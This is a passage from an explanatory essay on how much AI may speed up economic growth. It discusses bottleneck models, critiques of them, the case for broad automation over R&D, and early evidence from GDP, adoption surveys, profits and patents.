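Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who developed the field-level model, points out that the slowest tasks hold back each research field, and the slowest fields then hold back the economy. He calls this "double averaging down."

As a rough illustration, suppose annual productivity growth rises from 1% to 16% in digital industries, and from 1% to 3% in industries that depend on laboratories and physical engineering. These are about the multiples in Anthropic's most ambitious scenario, and the gap between 16% and 3% already reflects the bottlenecks within laboratory research. Suppose also that each group makes up half the economy, which is far more than the digital industries' actual share. Growth then starts at 9.5% a year, the average of the two rates. At θ = −1, the digital share falls to under 9% of the economy within 20 years, and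 growth falls to about 4%.

That is still four times the growth before AI. Benjamin Jones stresses that far smaller accelerations would also matter a great deal. If growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year and stayed there, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times if growth stayed at 1.8%.

The same reasoning applies to health. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a breakthrough against one disease extends lives by less than its success in the laboratory suggests. Adding decades to average lifespan would require progress against many diseases at once.

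### Reasons to expect much more

Software and algorithms are inputs to nearly every other industry, but the arithmetic above treats digital products mainly as things people buy. If better software raised productivity growth in the other 90% of the example economy by half a percentage point a year, it would add 0.45 points to overall growth. That is more than the digital sector's direct contribution after ten years in the pessimistic case, and it would not shrink as digital products became cheap. What digital fields add to the whole economy therefore depends largely on how much they help hospitals, farms and factories.

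Coey's main complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is that Jones and Tonetti's model contains almost nothing specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, when most tasks become cheap, whoever improves one of the remaining expensive ones can make a fortune. That should draw inventors to the bottlenecks, but only where money can buy a faster method.

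Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The model also assumes that research will turn effort into ideas as it did in the past, although AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. And it leaves out digital workers, which a company could add as fast as it could pay for computing, while the human workforce grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti could treat a digital worker as an unusually good machine, so that dispute is more about speed than about the model's structure. Coey doesn't build an alternative model, so there is no competing growth figure.

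Other critics doubt that past automation is a useful guide. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had much effect on the economy. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030 and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Human labour would then no longer be a bottleneck, though others, such as energy, would remain. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* reports that many growth models predict growth of 20% a year or more once machines can do every task.

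Jones and Tonetti's model does the same, so the two sides agree on most of the economics. They disagree about when machines will be able to do physical jobs such as rewiring old buildings and looking after confused patients at night. Charles Jones's favourite cautionary example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless-car race in the desert in 2005. Robots that learn many jobs at once could spread faster than self-driving cars, which had to learn only one, but manufacturers still have to build millions of them. Digital research can speed up the development of the robots' software much more than it can speed up their manufacture.

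Even without robots, AI research might accelerate itself, subject to the limits on computing power. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell adds that progress may also depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide a problem among themselves and combine their results.

### Automating ordinary work instead

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the debate pays too much attention to research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they calculate that R&D accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Output per hour grew about 1.9% a year, of which private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points and public R&D, they estimate, roughly as much. About half the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

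The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. An AI system that can do ordinary office work therefore has a much larger market than one that can only do research. Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job require only abstract reasoning. They argue that by the time AI can do the other eight, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

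The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. Growth accounting counts the gains from a new machine as the result of investment, even when the company bought it only because research had made it worth buying. Without the research, companies would have kept buying the old machines, and each extra one would have added less than the one before. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the data may understate research's effects, but doubt that correcting for this could make research the main source of growth.

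A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, argues that AI research could still be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and their employers understand the work well. The value of research also comes from the best of many ideas, so an AI system that is often wrong can still be useful there, though not in surgery. These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, but they don't apply to most laboratory science.

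If Erdil and Barnett are right, most of AI's economic value will come from outside digital research, and much of it won't be innovation in the usual sense. For example, a company that replaces its invoice clerks with software produces the same invoices more cheaply. Digital fields could then lead in innovation while contributing only a small part of AI's economic value.

### What the statistics show so far

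The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But GDP includes the construction of a data centre whether or not it later leads to any discoveries. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* concludes that AI has so far mainly raised demand, and that the boost to productivity is probably still to come.

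The official figures may also understate US growth. Epoch AI estimates the gap at about 0.3 percentage points, because the figures miss most of the income Nvidia earns from designing chips in America and having them made abroad. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Corrected figures would show that the country earns more from chips, which is some evidence that digital design creates value, but they wouldn't show that the chips' users had become more productive.

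Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on which companies a survey covers and what it asks. The Richmond Fed cites a Stanford figure of 78% for 2024, while Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, put the share at a quarter. A survey that asks large companies whether any department uses AI will get a much higher figure than one that counts every small shop. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now does tasks they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

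Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This is weak evidence against productivity gains, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs and prices, clients gain, but the firms' profits may not change. The 37% also includes effects of any size, so it would not show a small effect growing into a large one.

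Counts of output in digital fields, such as graph records and mathematics preprints, have risen sharply. These counts don't measure what the output is worth, and nobody has yet shown a matching rise in its value.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Suppose customers spend 0.1% of GDP on AI services this year and the same next year, when their money buys 13 times as much. If they increase their purchases steadily as the price falls, the extra services are worth about 2.6 times what they spend, or 0.26% of GDP. That is a large gain from such a small industry, but it is much smaller than the 13-fold increase in quantity because customers buy the most valuable uses first.

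Many digital results, such as free algorithms and published proofs, have no price and add nothing to GDP until someone uses them to make or save money. The agency that calculates US GDP is the BEA, and its *Research Spotlights* notes that the national accounts don't record free services consistently. GDP also largely omits better health. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more than anything AI does for economic growth.

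Patents are a poor way to compare fields, because nobody can patent a theorem and many software companies prefer to keep their methods secret, while drug companies patent almost everything. Patents are also slow to appear, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. Applications filed in autumn 2026 will mostly become public in spring 2028.

Productivity by industry would be more useful, especially for industries that use a lot of software but sell little of it, such as trucking and hospitals. If digital research is helping the rest of the economy, productivity in those industries should start to grow faster. BEA's *Digital Economy* lists the latest detailed US industry accounts, which came out in April 2026 and end in 2024. At that pace, the figures for 2026 will arrive in spring 2028.
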